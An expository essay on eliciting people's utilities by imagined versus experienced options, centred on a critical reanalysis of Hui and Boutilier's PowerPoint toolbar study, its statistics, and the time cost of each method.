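# Asking people what they want by experience or by imagination: time, fatigue and consistency in utility elicitation

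## What are the two ways of asking people what they want?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions or offering them choices. Doctors do it when they ask a patient to weigh a longer life against an unpleasant treatment, manufacturers do it before they settle on a design, and software developers do it when a program has to act on somebody's behalf. There are two broad ways to do this. A conceptual query describes the options, perhaps with pictures, and the person answers by imagining them. An experiential query lets the person use or live through each option before choosing.

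Imagining is obviously quicker, and it seems plausible that trying things out gives better answers, but the size of both differences has to be measured by experiment. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (Hui and Boutilier, 2012), first presented in 2008, compares the two kinds of query in one such experiment. The two Toronto computer scientists wanted to know what kind of help people like from software that guesses what the user is trying to do, and such software needs more from its users than a list of favourites.

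### Why a ranking is not enough

For example, a word-completion program may suggest a word when someone types "exp". If the person wants "expectation", the suggestion "expectation" is exactly right. "Expected" is partly right, because accepting it and fixing the ending saves a few keystrokes. "Expensive" is wrong, and the person has to read and ignore it. The program can also make no suggestion. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, rank the four outcomes in the same order: exactly right, partly right, no suggestion, wrong.

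Suppose the program's best guess has a 60% chance of being partly right and a 40% chance of being wrong. The users' shared ranking isn't enough to decide whether to show the guess, because the decision also depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. That requires a utility function for each user, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for that person. The scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome (a wrong word) to 1 for the best (the exact word). Suppose both users put "no suggestion" at 0.4, but Ana puts a partly right word at 0.75 and Ben, who hates fixing endings, puts it at 0.5.

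The expected utility of showing the guess is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its chance, added up. For Ana that is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45, which is higher than the 0.4 for silence, so she prefers to see the guess. For Ben it is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so he prefers silence. Ana wants to see such a guess if its chance of being partly right is above about 53%, and Ben wants to see it if that chance is above 80%.

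Numbers that only rank outcomes can't be averaged to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why with an example. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers express only an order, the 5 could be relabelled as 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better even though nobody's preferences had changed.

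Developers commonly train language models on judgments of the form "response A is better than response B". In a related result, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training algorithm that uses only such comparisons, however many it gets, can pick the most preferred model in every case. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while a rival model has slightly better style on two others. The rival wins two comparisons to one, even though the medical correction is worth 100 on their scale and the two stylistic improvements only 0.2 each. Counting how often people choose each response does not solve the problem. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to one with it, and the same is true of dangerous advice, so both improvements score close to 100%.

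Commercial assistants constantly face Ana and Ben's problem. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains it. In their simplified account, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. (The real scoring is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's length, among other things.) If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. Adding 0.25 to all three scores gives 1, 0 and 0.25, a utility function on the 0-to-1 scale with "no suggestion" at 0.25. The 25% in this account is a target that the developers set for everybody, not a measurement of how much any particular programmer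 minds a bad suggestion.

One can try to derive the number from time instead. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) did this for GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant, in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. Their rule hides a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is below a threshold, which is the time spent checking it and waiting for it divided by the writing time that acceptance would save. If writing the code by hand takes 30 seconds and touching up an accepted suggestion takes 10, acceptance saves 20 seconds. With 4 seconds of checking and no wait, the threshold is then 4/20, or 20%. The rule is sensible, but the inputs are hard to get. Their best attempt to predict checking time from the code and the suggestion explained only 13% of the variation, so in practice they used the chance of acceptance alone. Two programmers with identical timings can also differ a good deal in how much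 an interruption bothers them, and the only way to learn that is to ask them, or at least watch them choose.

### Measuring with gambles

One way to get a number like 0.75 from a person is to measure value in money, as Whitfill and Slocum did when they asked people what they would pay for an improvement. The older method in decision theory uses probability, which suits an assistant rather well because showing an uncertain suggestion is already a gamble.

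A standard gamble, written SG(p), is a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. Since the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. So if a person is indifferent between SG(0.75) and some outcome between the two, that outcome has a utility of 0.75. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If a sure trip to Bangkok seems as good to them as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 for them.

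The method assumes that people judge lotteries by expected utility, so the answers of someone who dislikes risk itself will reflect both that dislike and how much they value the outcomes. Each person's numbers are also on their own scale. If Ana and Ben both put silence at 0.4, it may still not be equally good for both, because Ben's scale might run from mildly irritating to mildly pleasant while Ana's runs from misery to delight.

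Hui and Boutilier also consider the standard gamble query, "at what probability would you be indifferent?", practically impossible to answer with confidence. People may not know whether their own figure is 0.7 or 0.8. Hui and Boutilier therefore used the bound query, which fixes the probability and asks only which option the person prefers. Boutilier notes in his lecture slides, *Utility Elicitation*, that a yes or no is easier to give but carries much less information, because it only narrows the range. For example, an outcome's utility is below 0.5 if the person prefers SG(0.5) to it, and above 0.5 if they prefer the outcome.

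Repeating this with a probability near the middle of the remaining range each time shrinks the range quickly. Here is how it might go for Ana's partly right word, with probabilities in tenths as in Hui and Boutilier's procedure.

| Ana chooses between a partly right word and … | She prefers | Range left for its utility |
|---|---|---|
| SG(0.5): exact word 5 times in 10, wrong word 5 times | the partly right word | 0.5 to 1 |
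| SG(0.7): exact word 7 times in 10, wrong word 3 times | the partly right word | 0.7 to 1 |
| SG(0.8): exact word 8 times in 10, wrong word 2 times | the gamble | 0.7 to 0.8 |

After three questions the range is 0.1 wide, the width at which Hui and Boutilier stopped. If Ana had also preferred the partly right word in the last row, the range would have been 0.8 to 1, and a fourth question at SG(0.9) would have narrowed it to a width of 0.1.

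The procedure is efficient, but it never goes back, so if Ana answers the first question wrong, every later question is about the wrong half of the scale. The questions also get harder as they go. Choosing between a partly right word and SG(0.5) may be easy for her, but SG(0.7) and SG(0.8) are both close to her real value, one on either side. The number of questions also adds up. Hui and Boutilier's assistant had eighteen possible outcomes, which leaves sixteen to place between the best and the worst. At three or four questions each, that makes 48 to 64 questions if the questioner treats every outcome separately.

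An assistant could often stop asking sooner. In the earlier example, the guess has a 60% chance of being partly right. Suppose Ana's utility for silence is already known to be 0.4. After she answers the second question, her utility for a partly right word is known to be at least 0.7. Showing the guess is therefore worth at least 0.42, which is more than silence, so the program should show it. The third question makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change that decision.

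### One question, put both ways

A bound query can take either form. Consider the middle row of the table. As a conceptual query it might read like this:

> Imagine using two programs to write many messages. Program A suggests exactly the word you want 7 times out of 10, and a wrong word the other 3 times. Program B always suggests a word that is partly right and saves you a few keystrokes. Which program would you rather use?

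A screenshot of each kind of suggestion would go with the text. Ana reads, pictures herself typing, and answers.

An experiential query gives Ana much less to read. She types ten words with program A, which shows the exact word seven times and a wrong word three times, in random order. Then she types ten words with program B, which shows a partly right word every time. She considers what she liked and disliked about each program and picks one. Hui and Boutilier used this design for a different task, changing the font of a phrase in PowerPoint. Participants did the task ten times with each option, so answering a single yes-or-no question took twenty tasks.

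The two versions are logically the same question, and the answer to either one sets the same bound at 0.7, but they require quite different work from Ana. In the conceptual version, she has to understand the description, guess how annoying a wrong suggestion is, multiply that annoyance by three in ten, and do the same for program B. In the experiential version, she lives through the probability as seven good moments and three bad ones, so she doesn't have to interpret a number.

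Measuring more precisely requires more tasks. Ten tasks can represent 0.7 exactly but not 0.75. Steps of 0.05 would need twenty tasks for each option, and steps of 0.01 would need a hundred.

Both versions also differ slightly from the textbook standard gamble, which is normally a single draw that leaves the person with either the best outcome or the worst. Here the person faces a mixture of the two outcomes repeatedly, so the good and bad luck roughly even out. This is realistic for word completion, probably more so than the textbook version. It would not work for a decision about surgery, because nobody can have the operation repeatedly and then say whether they would have preferred the medicine.

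### What the answers measure

To say what has changed if Ana answers the two versions differently, we need to distinguish several meanings of "utility". *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates them. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which is how modern economists use the word. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is how the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it in the eighteenth century. Predicted utility is what a person believes the experience will be like.

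Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility. An economist who watched only his choices would conclude that he does not mind the shocks.

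Both kinds of query end in a choice, so strictly speaking both measure decision utility. When a conceptual query concerns something unfamiliar, people base their choice on predicted utility, and they can predict badly. In an experiential query, they choose from their memory of something they have felt. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish instant utility, the pleasure or discomfort of the moment, from remembered utility, a person's later judgment of the whole episode.

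People's memory of an experience can differ widely from the experience itself. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment with 682 patients undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. This was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what had come just before. These patients had more discomfort in total, yet they rated the procedure as less bad, because the memory of an episode depends mostly on its worst moment and its end. Something similar could happen on a small scale in an experiential query, where program A may seem worse if the three wrong words come last than if they come first. Random order spreads this effect across a group of people, but any one person's answer may still be skewed.

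Experienced utility also doesn't settle what somebody ought to want. Kahneman and colleagues say their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment has determined that the quality of the experience is what counts. A user might enjoy having a program finish every sentence but still prefer to write without it to keep up their spelling.

So far we have assumed that Ana has a preference about partly right words, and that the only problem is measuring it accurately. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic argued that people often have no existing preference about complex or unfamiliar options. They form one when asked, and the way of asking affects the result. Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks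 the research best fits the third umpire.

Much of the evidence comes from gambling, including a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered players an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When players had to choose between the bets, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the one with the big prize, including 87% of those who had just chosen the other one. Economists tried to eliminate this result with better incentives and tighter controls, but for years they mostly failed. It did disappear in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That is mildly encouraging for experiential methods,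 although twenty rounds of typing are very different from a market that punishes mistakes.

Standard gamble queries and bound queries could give different utilities for the same person, whether that person imagines the options or tries them. In a standard gamble query, people fill in a number, the probability at which they are indifferent, whereas in a bound query they make a choice. Slovic describes a problem where filling in a number and choosing gave different results. It involved two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by those values, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

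If Slovic is right, the conceptual answer is not necessarily mistaken when it disagrees with the experiential one. Slovic quotes a comparison from earlier work on environmental surveys, in which the people who design the questions are architects helping to build a preference, not archaeologists digging one up. On that view, both methods may help to form the preference, and the researcher should find out which answer the person would stand by later. This seems right for new software, about which few people have settled opinions. It is less convincing for a wrong word that pops up in the middle of a sentence, which most people find irritating whether or not a researcher asks.

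### Experience comes in degrees

There are degrees between imagining something and experiencing it. Somebody choosing a word completer could read a paragraph about it, look at screenshots, watch a colleague use it, type ten words with it, or have it on their phone for a month, with each step leaving less to imagine. Hamilton and Thompson (2007), in *Is There a Substitute for Direct Experience?*, found that more contact with a product led consumers to think about it more concretely, and shifted their preferences towards products that were easy to use and away from ones that were more desirable but harder to use.

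A conceptual query with screenshots is closer to real experience than one in plain text, but even ten tasks in a laboratory fall well short of real life. Hui and Boutilier's participants copied font styles the researchers had picked, in sentences the researchers had written. They felt the effort of clicking and searching, but they still had to imagine caring about the slides. A session of ten tasks also can't show whether an irritation fades after a week or gets worse.

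A short trial can also miss rare problems that a written description could mention in one sentence. Suppose a word completer makes an embarrassing substitution once in every two hundred suggestions. About 95% of people who try it for ten words will never see this happen, and they will choose as if it never does.

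## What did the direct comparison of the two methods find?

Hui and Boutilier were designing an assistant for people who write slides in PowerPoint. People who want key terms to stand out tend to reuse a few styles, such as bold red italics in a larger size, and each style takes several clicks to apply. The assistant predicts the next style from the person's actions and displays a small toolbar. Each icon shows the letters "Aa" in a complete style, and one click applies that style to the selected words. The person can also pick a nearly right icon and fix the rest by hand, or keep typing until the toolbar disappears.

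Hui and Boutilier planned to question a few people thoroughly in advance and group the resulting utility functions into types. The finished assistant would then estimate each new user's type from their behaviour, since nobody would answer hours of questions to get a better font toolbar. For this they wanted a complete utility function from every participant, so they measured every outcome to the same precision, even where a rougher figure would have been enough for a particular decision.

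### Eighteen kinds of toolbar

Each slide in the experiment showed the same sentence twice. The upper copy contained a styled phrase, and the participant had to give that phrase the same style in the lower copy. Every style differed from plain text in four of seven possible features: bold, italics, underline, shadow, larger size, colour and font. Styling the phrase by hand therefore took four steps, and a perfect icon replaced all four.

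The researchers varied three attributes.

| Attribute | Levels | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion quality | 0, 2 or 4 | Steps saved by the best icon on the toolbar |
| Toolbar length | 1, 5 or 10 | Number of icons to look through |
| Neediness | low or high | How much help the person needs with the task |

A toolbar's quality depends only on its best icon. A ten-icon toolbar of quality 4 contains a perfect icon, but the participant still has to find it. *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces* (Hui, Gustafson and colleagues, 2008) uses a standard rule, under which search time grows in proportion to the number of items for novices, but only with the logarithm of that number for experts. Nobody could become an expert on the font toolbar, because its icons kept changing.

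An assistant would normally have to infer a user's neediness from signs such as long pauses or browsing through menus without choosing anything. In the laboratory, the researchers simulated neediness by making the task harder. The styles used eight colours and ten fonts on low-neediness slides, but seven shades of red and four similar fonts on high-neediness slides. The icons came from the same narrow set, so they were hard to tell apart too. This is a slightly odd stand-in for needing help, since it also makes the help harder to use.

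Two levels of neediness, three lengths and three qualities make eighteen outcomes. The researchers set the ends of the utility scale themselves, assigning 1 to the best outcome, a single perfect icon on a low-neediness slide, and 0 to the worst, ten useless icons on a high-neediness slide.

For example, a participant in the experiential group compared SG(0.5) with a five-icon toolbar whose best icon saves two steps. She formatted five phrases with the single perfect icon and five with ten useless icons and shades of red, then formatted ten phrases with the five-icon toolbar.

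### Thirty minutes or two hours

Thirteen people were in the conceptual group and eight others were in the experiential group. Another 17 tried two procedures that mixed trial and imagination. The conceptual procedure took 30 minutes on average. The experiential one took two hours, which the researchers split into two sessions.

Hui and Boutilier report that people in the experiential group became tired early. They needed breaks, partly to avoid mixing up the toolbars they had tried. The conceptual group didn't seem tired, but its members sometimes gave answers inconsistent with their earlier ones.

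The experiential queries needed little explanation because participants could see what each toolbar did. The conceptual queries were often hard to explain, partly because participants first had to understand how much work the task took by hand and what the different qualities of help meant.

The researchers measured session lengths, but their other findings are impressions. They didn't use a fatigue scale, count the contradictions or test anyone's understanding. They also don't say whether anyone in the experiential group gave contradictory answers.

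The paper gives little support for its finding that imagining led to less consistent answers, and it isn't clear what would count as a contradiction. Because the procedure never goes back, no answer about a toolbar can contradict an earlier one about the same toolbar. Even an exhausted participant answering at random would look perfectly consistent on any one outcome. Participants could have placed a useless toolbar above an otherwise identical perfect one, or said that they had changed their minds, but the paper gives no details.

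### Most toolbars scored higher after use

The 21 utility functions varied widely. For some people, utility rose steadily with the quality of the suggestions, while others saw little value in anything short of a perfect suggestion. Utility generally rose or stayed the same as suggestions improved, and generally fell or stayed the same as toolbars got longer. Neediness had no consistent effect.

On low-neediness slides, one participant in the experiential group gave ten useless icons a utility between 0 and 0.1. When one of the ten icons was perfect, she was indifferent between that toolbar and SG(0.8), so its utility was 0.8. A single perfect icon has a utility of 1 by definition, so having to look through nine extra icons lowered the utility by 0.2.

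Hui and Boutilier first compared the two groups' average utilities all together using Hotelling's T², a version of the t-test for several measurements at once. The difference was significant at p < 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would turn up less than 1% of the time if the form of the question made no difference.

The researchers then tested each outcome separately. A t score is the gap between two group averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap, and with 21 people it must be beyond ±2.093 to be significant at the 5% level. The only significant difference was for a single useless icon on a low-neediness slide. Most of the other t scores were also positive, meaning the experiential group gave those outcomes higher utilities on average, including several with partly right or wrong suggestions.

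There was at least one exception. On high-neediness slides, a toolbar with one perfect icon among ten was worse than people had imagined. Hui and Boutilier suggest that the conceptual group had not expected much trouble finding the right icon, which seems likely given that the other nine were in similar shades of red.

Their explanation for the general pattern is that people underrate help they would use repeatedly when they only imagine using it. The experiential group did twenty tasks for every question, while the conceptual group only thought about them. Saving four clicks once is trivial, but someone who has just formatted twenty phrases has a better idea of how the clicks add up.

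A shift in these numbers could change what the assistant does. Suppose the participant above could have either a ten-icon toolbar certain to include the right style, worth 0.8 to her, or a single icon that is right with probability p. If a single useless icon is worth 0.2 to her, the single icon is better when p is above 75%. If a useless icon is worth 0.5, the threshold falls to 60%. The 0.2 and 0.5 are invented, because the paper gives t scores for the eighteen outcomes but not the average utilities, so a reader can't tell whether a typical gap was 0.05 or 0.3.

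### Did people really value the help more?

The difference was clearest for a single useless icon, which doesn't fit this explanation well. It saves no steps, however many times somebody sees it. If trying the toolbar mainly taught people how much effort it saves, the perfect and partly right icons should have gained the most.

People may overestimate how annoying a wrong suggestion will be, since one wrong icon is easy to ignore and soon goes away. Hui and Boutilier also mention that participants may get some satisfaction from having help available at all, which might extend to bad help.

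The scale itself is another possible explanation. Every utility is relative to the best and worst outcomes, so if the worst outcome is more unpleasant than people imagined, the utilities of the outcomes in between rise. Suppose someone imagines that the best toolbar would give her 10 points of satisfaction, one with a single useless icon 3, and the worst 0. The single useless icon then has a utility of 0.3. When she tries the worst toolbar, she finds searching through its ten useless icons in shades of red so unpleasant that she rates it −5. Her ratings of the other two stay the same, but the single useless icon's utility rises to (3 + 5)/(10 + 5), or about 0.53.

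A change of this kind lifts the outcomes near the bottom of the scale the most. That would fit the one clear difference and the higher scores for partly right and wrong suggestions, as well as the exception, where similar reds made a perfect icon hard to find. On this reading, the people who only imagined the toolbars mostly underestimated how tiresome the high-neediness slides were. Experience would have taught them that, not that repeated help is more valuable than it sounds. The published t scores can't show which explanation is right, but this one seems at least as good as the paper's.

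The experiment also lacked an outcome with no toolbar. The shortest toolbar had one icon, so participants never compared having a suggestion with having none. Hui and Boutilier conclude that users see value in automated help even for a task as simple as highlighting, but their data show only that people prefer good suggestions to bad ones. An assistant deciding whether to interrupt someone needs a utility for making no suggestion, and these eighteen outcomes do not provide one.

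### How strong is the statistical evidence?

The T² result is the main evidence that the two methods give different answers. T² is the square of the largest t score that any weighted combination of the outcomes can produce. A combination might be the utility of one toolbar plus half that of another, minus that of a third. With many outcomes and few people, some combination will always separate the two groups neatly, even if they differ only by chance, so the threshold for significance has to be very high.

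The calculation is short. There are n₁ = 13 people in one group and n₂ = 8 in the other. Two of the eighteen utilities are 0 and 1 for everybody, which leaves k = 16 that can vary. The usual way to get a p-value is to convert T² into an F statistic:

F = T² × (n₁ + n₂ − k − 1) / (k × (n₁ + n₂ − 2))

Here that is T² × 4/(16 × 19), or T²/76, and the F distribution has 16 and 4 degrees of freedom. The second figure is only 4 because the test covers 16 outcomes with data from 21 people. The 1% threshold for this distribution is 14.154, according to *Upper Critical Values of the F Distribution*, a reference table from NIST, the American standards institute. T² therefore has to be above about 1,076, which requires a combination of outcomes with a t score of nearly 33. The largest t score for any single outcome was no more than about 2.5.

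A combination can separate two groups far better than any single outcome does, so a score of 33 isn't impossible. Even if the method made no difference, the best combination would have a t score above 9 about half the time. But Hui and Boutilier report neither the value of T² nor the degrees of freedom, so readers can't check the p-value. A common shortcut for large samples is to compare T² with the chi-squared distribution instead, where the 1% threshold is 32. With 21 people and sixteen outcomes, T² would pass that threshold about 90% of the time even if there were no real difference between the groups. The paper doesn't indicate whether they used this shortcut.

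Their only technical note is that they used a pseudoinverse, which replaces a step in the calculation that fails when a variable has the same value for everybody. They would have needed it if they included all eighteen outcomes, because two had fixed utilities. If they also counted those two as variables when they looked up the p-value, they had only 2 degrees of freedom.

Even a correct T² test is poorly suited to this comparison. It has to estimate how much each outcome varies and how it varies with every other outcome, which for sixteen outcomes means estimating 136 numbers from 21 people. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, call the test "very low powered" unless the people greatly outnumber the measurements, meaning that it usually misses real differences. This doesn't invalidate a positive result, but it does make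 one at p < 0.01 surprising.

Rosenblatt and colleagues get their own p-values by shuffling. Here that would mean randomly dividing the 21 people into groups of 13 and 8, recalculating T², and repeating this many times to see how often a random division gives a value at least as large as the real one. The 21 people can be divided in 203,490 ways, which is plenty for the comparison. The method also doesn't assume that utilities follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for numbers that run from 0 to 1 in coarse steps. Anyone who still had the original data could do this in a few minutes.

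The separate t-tests are easier to interpret but weak evidence. Sixteen tests at the 5% level give 0.8 false positives on average when no real differences exist, so one significant outcome is about what we would expect by chance. A standard correction for running sixteen tests would raise the threshold for t from 2.093 to about 3.4, and none of the outcomes would reach it. But the fifteen non-significant results don't show that the methods agree. With groups this small, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 times the standard deviation between people, which is very large.

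The many positive t scores aren't independent evidence, because they all come from the same 21 people. If one or two participants in the experiential group liked almost any toolbar, they would raise that group's average for nearly every outcome.

### Eight people, thirteen others

The wide differences between participants make this problem worse. Suppose half of all people give a toolbar a utility of 0.7 and the other half give it 0.3, whichever way they are asked. A group of eight with six enthusiasts would average 0.6, while a group of thirteen with six enthusiasts would average about 0.48, a gap of 0.12 from luck alone. A random group of eight will include at least six enthusiasts about one time in seven. Asking the same people both ways would have removed this problem but created another, because people who have used a toolbar for two hours can't imagine it without being influenced by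 that experience.

Hui and Boutilier don't report how they assigned people to the groups. Random assignment would at least have left any initial differences between the groups to chance. If people chose for themselves, those who agreed to two long sessions may have been keener on the software to begin with. Hui and Boutilier also don't report whether anyone missed the second session. If one or two people who hated the toolbar had dropped out, the remaining eight would have looked more favourable.

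We don't know who the participants were, either. For the two experiments in their paper on interface costs, Hui and colleagues recruited 12 volunteers from a pool of computer science graduate students. If the participants here came from the same pool, they were probably more comfortable with probabilities than most people. Most people would then find the conceptual queries even harder than these participants did.

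The researchers also treated the two groups differently in ways that have little to do with imagination. They asked the experiential group to reflect on likes and dislikes after each option, and the paper describes no such prompt for the conceptual group. Stopping to list a toolbar's good and bad points might change people's answers even if they had only seen a picture of it. The researchers also gave the conceptual group more explanation, and the way they described the toolbars could have influenced the answers.

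By the later questions, people in the experiential group had also formatted many phrases and had probably become quick at scanning icons. Their answers reflect the preferences of practised users, which may be what a designer wants for software that people use every day. But this means the comparison doesn't separate the effect of trying the particular options in a question from the effect of general experience with the toolbar.

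The fatigue that Hui and Boutilier report as a drawback of the experiential method may also have affected the utilities. Someone who has been copying font styles for an hour and a half will probably welcome anything that saves a click and be less patient with ten useless icons. Both reactions would raise the utilities in the middle of the scale. Few people highlight phrases for two hours at a stretch in ordinary work, so the experiential group may have valued the toolbar more than they would have at their own desks.

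### Is the experiential method more accurate?

In their introduction, Hui and Boutilier write that experiential elicitation "offers a more accurate means of assessing quantitative tradeoffs in preferences". At the end of their results, however, they say only that they believe the experiential answers are closer to people's true preferences, and concede that their set-up does not allow a definitive conclusion.

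The concession is right, and would be even with hundreds of participants and a flawless T² test, because such a test can only show that two sets of answers differ. Finding out which set is more accurate requires something to check both against, such as the toolbar settings people keep after a month of making their own slides, and the experiment had no such check.

The abstract makes a different claim, that an experiential approach helps people understand uncertain outcomes and appreciate the value of help over a series of tasks. *Developing a decision-theoretic user model for software customization assistance* (Hui, 2009), which announces a talk on the PhD work behind the paper, repeats this almost word for word. This claim is closer to what the researchers saw, since the experiential group did need less explanation. But that doesn't quite show that the group understood more, because someone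 who has just used two toolbars can say which one they liked without thinking about probabilities.

Nobody answered the same questions again on another day, so the experiment also didn't measure how stable either kind of answer is. A gap of 0.1 between the groups would matter much less to a designer if the same person's utility for a toolbar typically changed by 0.2 over a few days than if it hardly changed.

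## How long does each method take, and how tired do people get?

Hui and Boutilier's conceptual sessions averaged 30 minutes and their experiential sessions two hours, but those figures are for one toolbar with eighteen outcomes. Planning a similar study of another product requires knowing how many questions it will need and how long each will take. Hui and Boutilier report neither, though their design and session lengths allow a rough estimate.

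### How many questions fit into two hours?

The halving procedure ends in one of ten ranges, each 0.1 wide. Six of the ranges take three questions to reach, and the other four take four questions. If all ten are equally likely, the procedure averages 3.4 questions per outcome, or about 54 questions for the sixteen outcomes between the best and the worst.

Thirty minutes looks realistic for the conceptual group. It allows about 33 seconds for each of the 54 questions, enough time to read two descriptions, look at the screenshots and decide.

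Two hours would be too short for the experiential group. At 20 tasks per question, 54 questions make about 1,090 tasks, which would leave 6.6 seconds for each, with no time for breaks or for thinking about likes and dislikes. Formatting a phrase by hand took four steps, and many of the toolbars did not reduce that number.

The mixed procedures give a better idea of the real speed. Both started with the same training session. In one, people then answered only conceptual queries, and the session took 30 minutes on average. In the other, they also answered five experiential queries, and it took 60. Each experiential query therefore seems to have added about six minutes, or 18 seconds per task. At that speed, 54 queries would take almost five and a half hours, and two hours would be enough for about 20.

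The experiential group probably answered far fewer than 54 questions. People get faster with practice, but hardly three times faster. Some searches would have ended early, because someone who is indifferent between a toolbar and SG(0.8) has given the toolbar's exact utility. The researchers may also have let people compare a new toolbar with a gamble they had already tried. The sixteen outcomes and the nine gambles from SG(0.1) to SG(0.9) make 25 options, and trying each once takes only 250 tasks, or 75 minutes. But Hui and Boutilier describe every query as twenty tasks, and their participants already needed breaks to avoid confusing the options.

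The difference in time per question depends on the missing count. If both groups answered about 20 questions, trying the options took about four times as long per question as imagining them, the same ratio as the session lengths. If the conceptual group answered 54 questions and the experiential group about 20, it took roughly eleven times as long.

### Why precision is expensive

Suppose a researcher wants to measure utilities in steps of size d. Each option then needs 1/d tasks, and the two options in a question need 2/d. The number of questions is about log₂(1/d), the number of times one has to halve the scale to get down to d. Multiplying the two gives

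tasks per outcome ≈ (2/d) × log₂(1/d)

The formula gives about 23 tasks for d = 0.2, 66 for d = 0.1 and 173 for d = 0.05. The true averages are slightly higher because five, ten and twenty ranges can't be halved evenly every time. The table uses the true averages, with 18 seconds per task and 33 seconds per conceptual question.

| Step | Tasks per question | Questions per outcome | Tasks for 16 outcomes | Time by experience | Time by imagination |
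|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.4 | 384 | 1.9 hours | 21 minutes |
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.4 | 1,088 | 5.4 hours | 30 minutes |
| 0.05 | 40 | 4.4 | 2,816 | 14.1 hours | 39 minutes |

Halving the step nearly triples the time for the experiential method but adds only nine minutes to the conceptual one, since "15 times out of 20" takes no longer to read than "7 times out of 10". The last column slightly favors the conceptual method, though, because the extra questions are the hardest ones, about options the person finds almost equally good, and 33 seconds may not be enough to answer them well.

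Ten tasks are too few if the computer draws the toolbar at random for each one, with a 75% chance of the best toolbar. Only about 53% of people would see the best toolbar seven or eight times. The rest would see it too often or too rarely, and would be judging a noticeably different gamble from the one the researcher intended.

### Asking fewer questions

Sixteen separate measurements are necessary only if the utility of one toolbar gives no information about the utility of another. Suppose instead that a toolbar's utility is the sum of contributions from its quality, its length and the person's neediness. Setting the contribution of each attribute's worst level to 0 leaves one number for neediness, two for length and two for quality. The contributions of the best levels must add up to 1, so only four of these five numbers need to be measured. At 3.4 questions each, four measurements take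 about 14 questions, or 82 minutes of experiential tasks instead of five and a half hours.

Gajos and Weld relied on this kind of sum in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (2005). Their program Supple lays out control panels automatically, using dozens of weights such as how much worse a drop-down list is than a slider. To set these weights, people choose which of two versions of a panel they prefer. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and a second program, Arnauld, selects the next question to split the remaining combinations roughly in half.

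In an informal study with four users, Arnauld produced a usable set of weights in 10 to 15 minutes. Setting the weights by hand took two to three times as long, and the result was wrong 35% of the time. Two of the users had developed Supple and the other two were programmers, so other people might need longer. The users also judged the panels by looking at them, which is much faster than using each one ten times.

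A simple sum would probably have been wrong for the font toolbar, because it gives the quality of the suggestions the same contribution at every toolbar length. For some of Hui and Boutilier's participants, quality hardly mattered unless the toolbar had just one icon. One remedy is to learn the right structure from people who have already answered the full set of questions. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, did this with a database of utility functions from prenatal diagnosis, where parents weigh the risks of a test against what they might learn from it. The learned structure made it possible to estimate a new person's utilities from significantly fewer questions.

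Sorting people into types, as Hui and Boutilier planned to do, could reduce the number of questions further. Once the types are known, a researcher only has to ask the questions that best tell them apart. With four equally common types, two well-chosen yes-or-no questions could be enough. But some people still have to answer the long version first, and the reliability of the types depends on that sample. Eight people whose answers vary as widely as those of Hui and Boutilier's participants can't reveal much about which types exist.

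The third way to save time is to ask only what could change a decision. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), Boutilier points out that an assistant can usually make the best decision without knowing the whole utility function. Some outcomes can't occur in the situation at hand, and others matter so little that finding out about them costs more than it gains. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information.)

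*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that always asks the question with the highest value of information next, meaning the one expected to improve the decision most. It stops when the expected loss from deciding with the information already available falls below a chosen limit.

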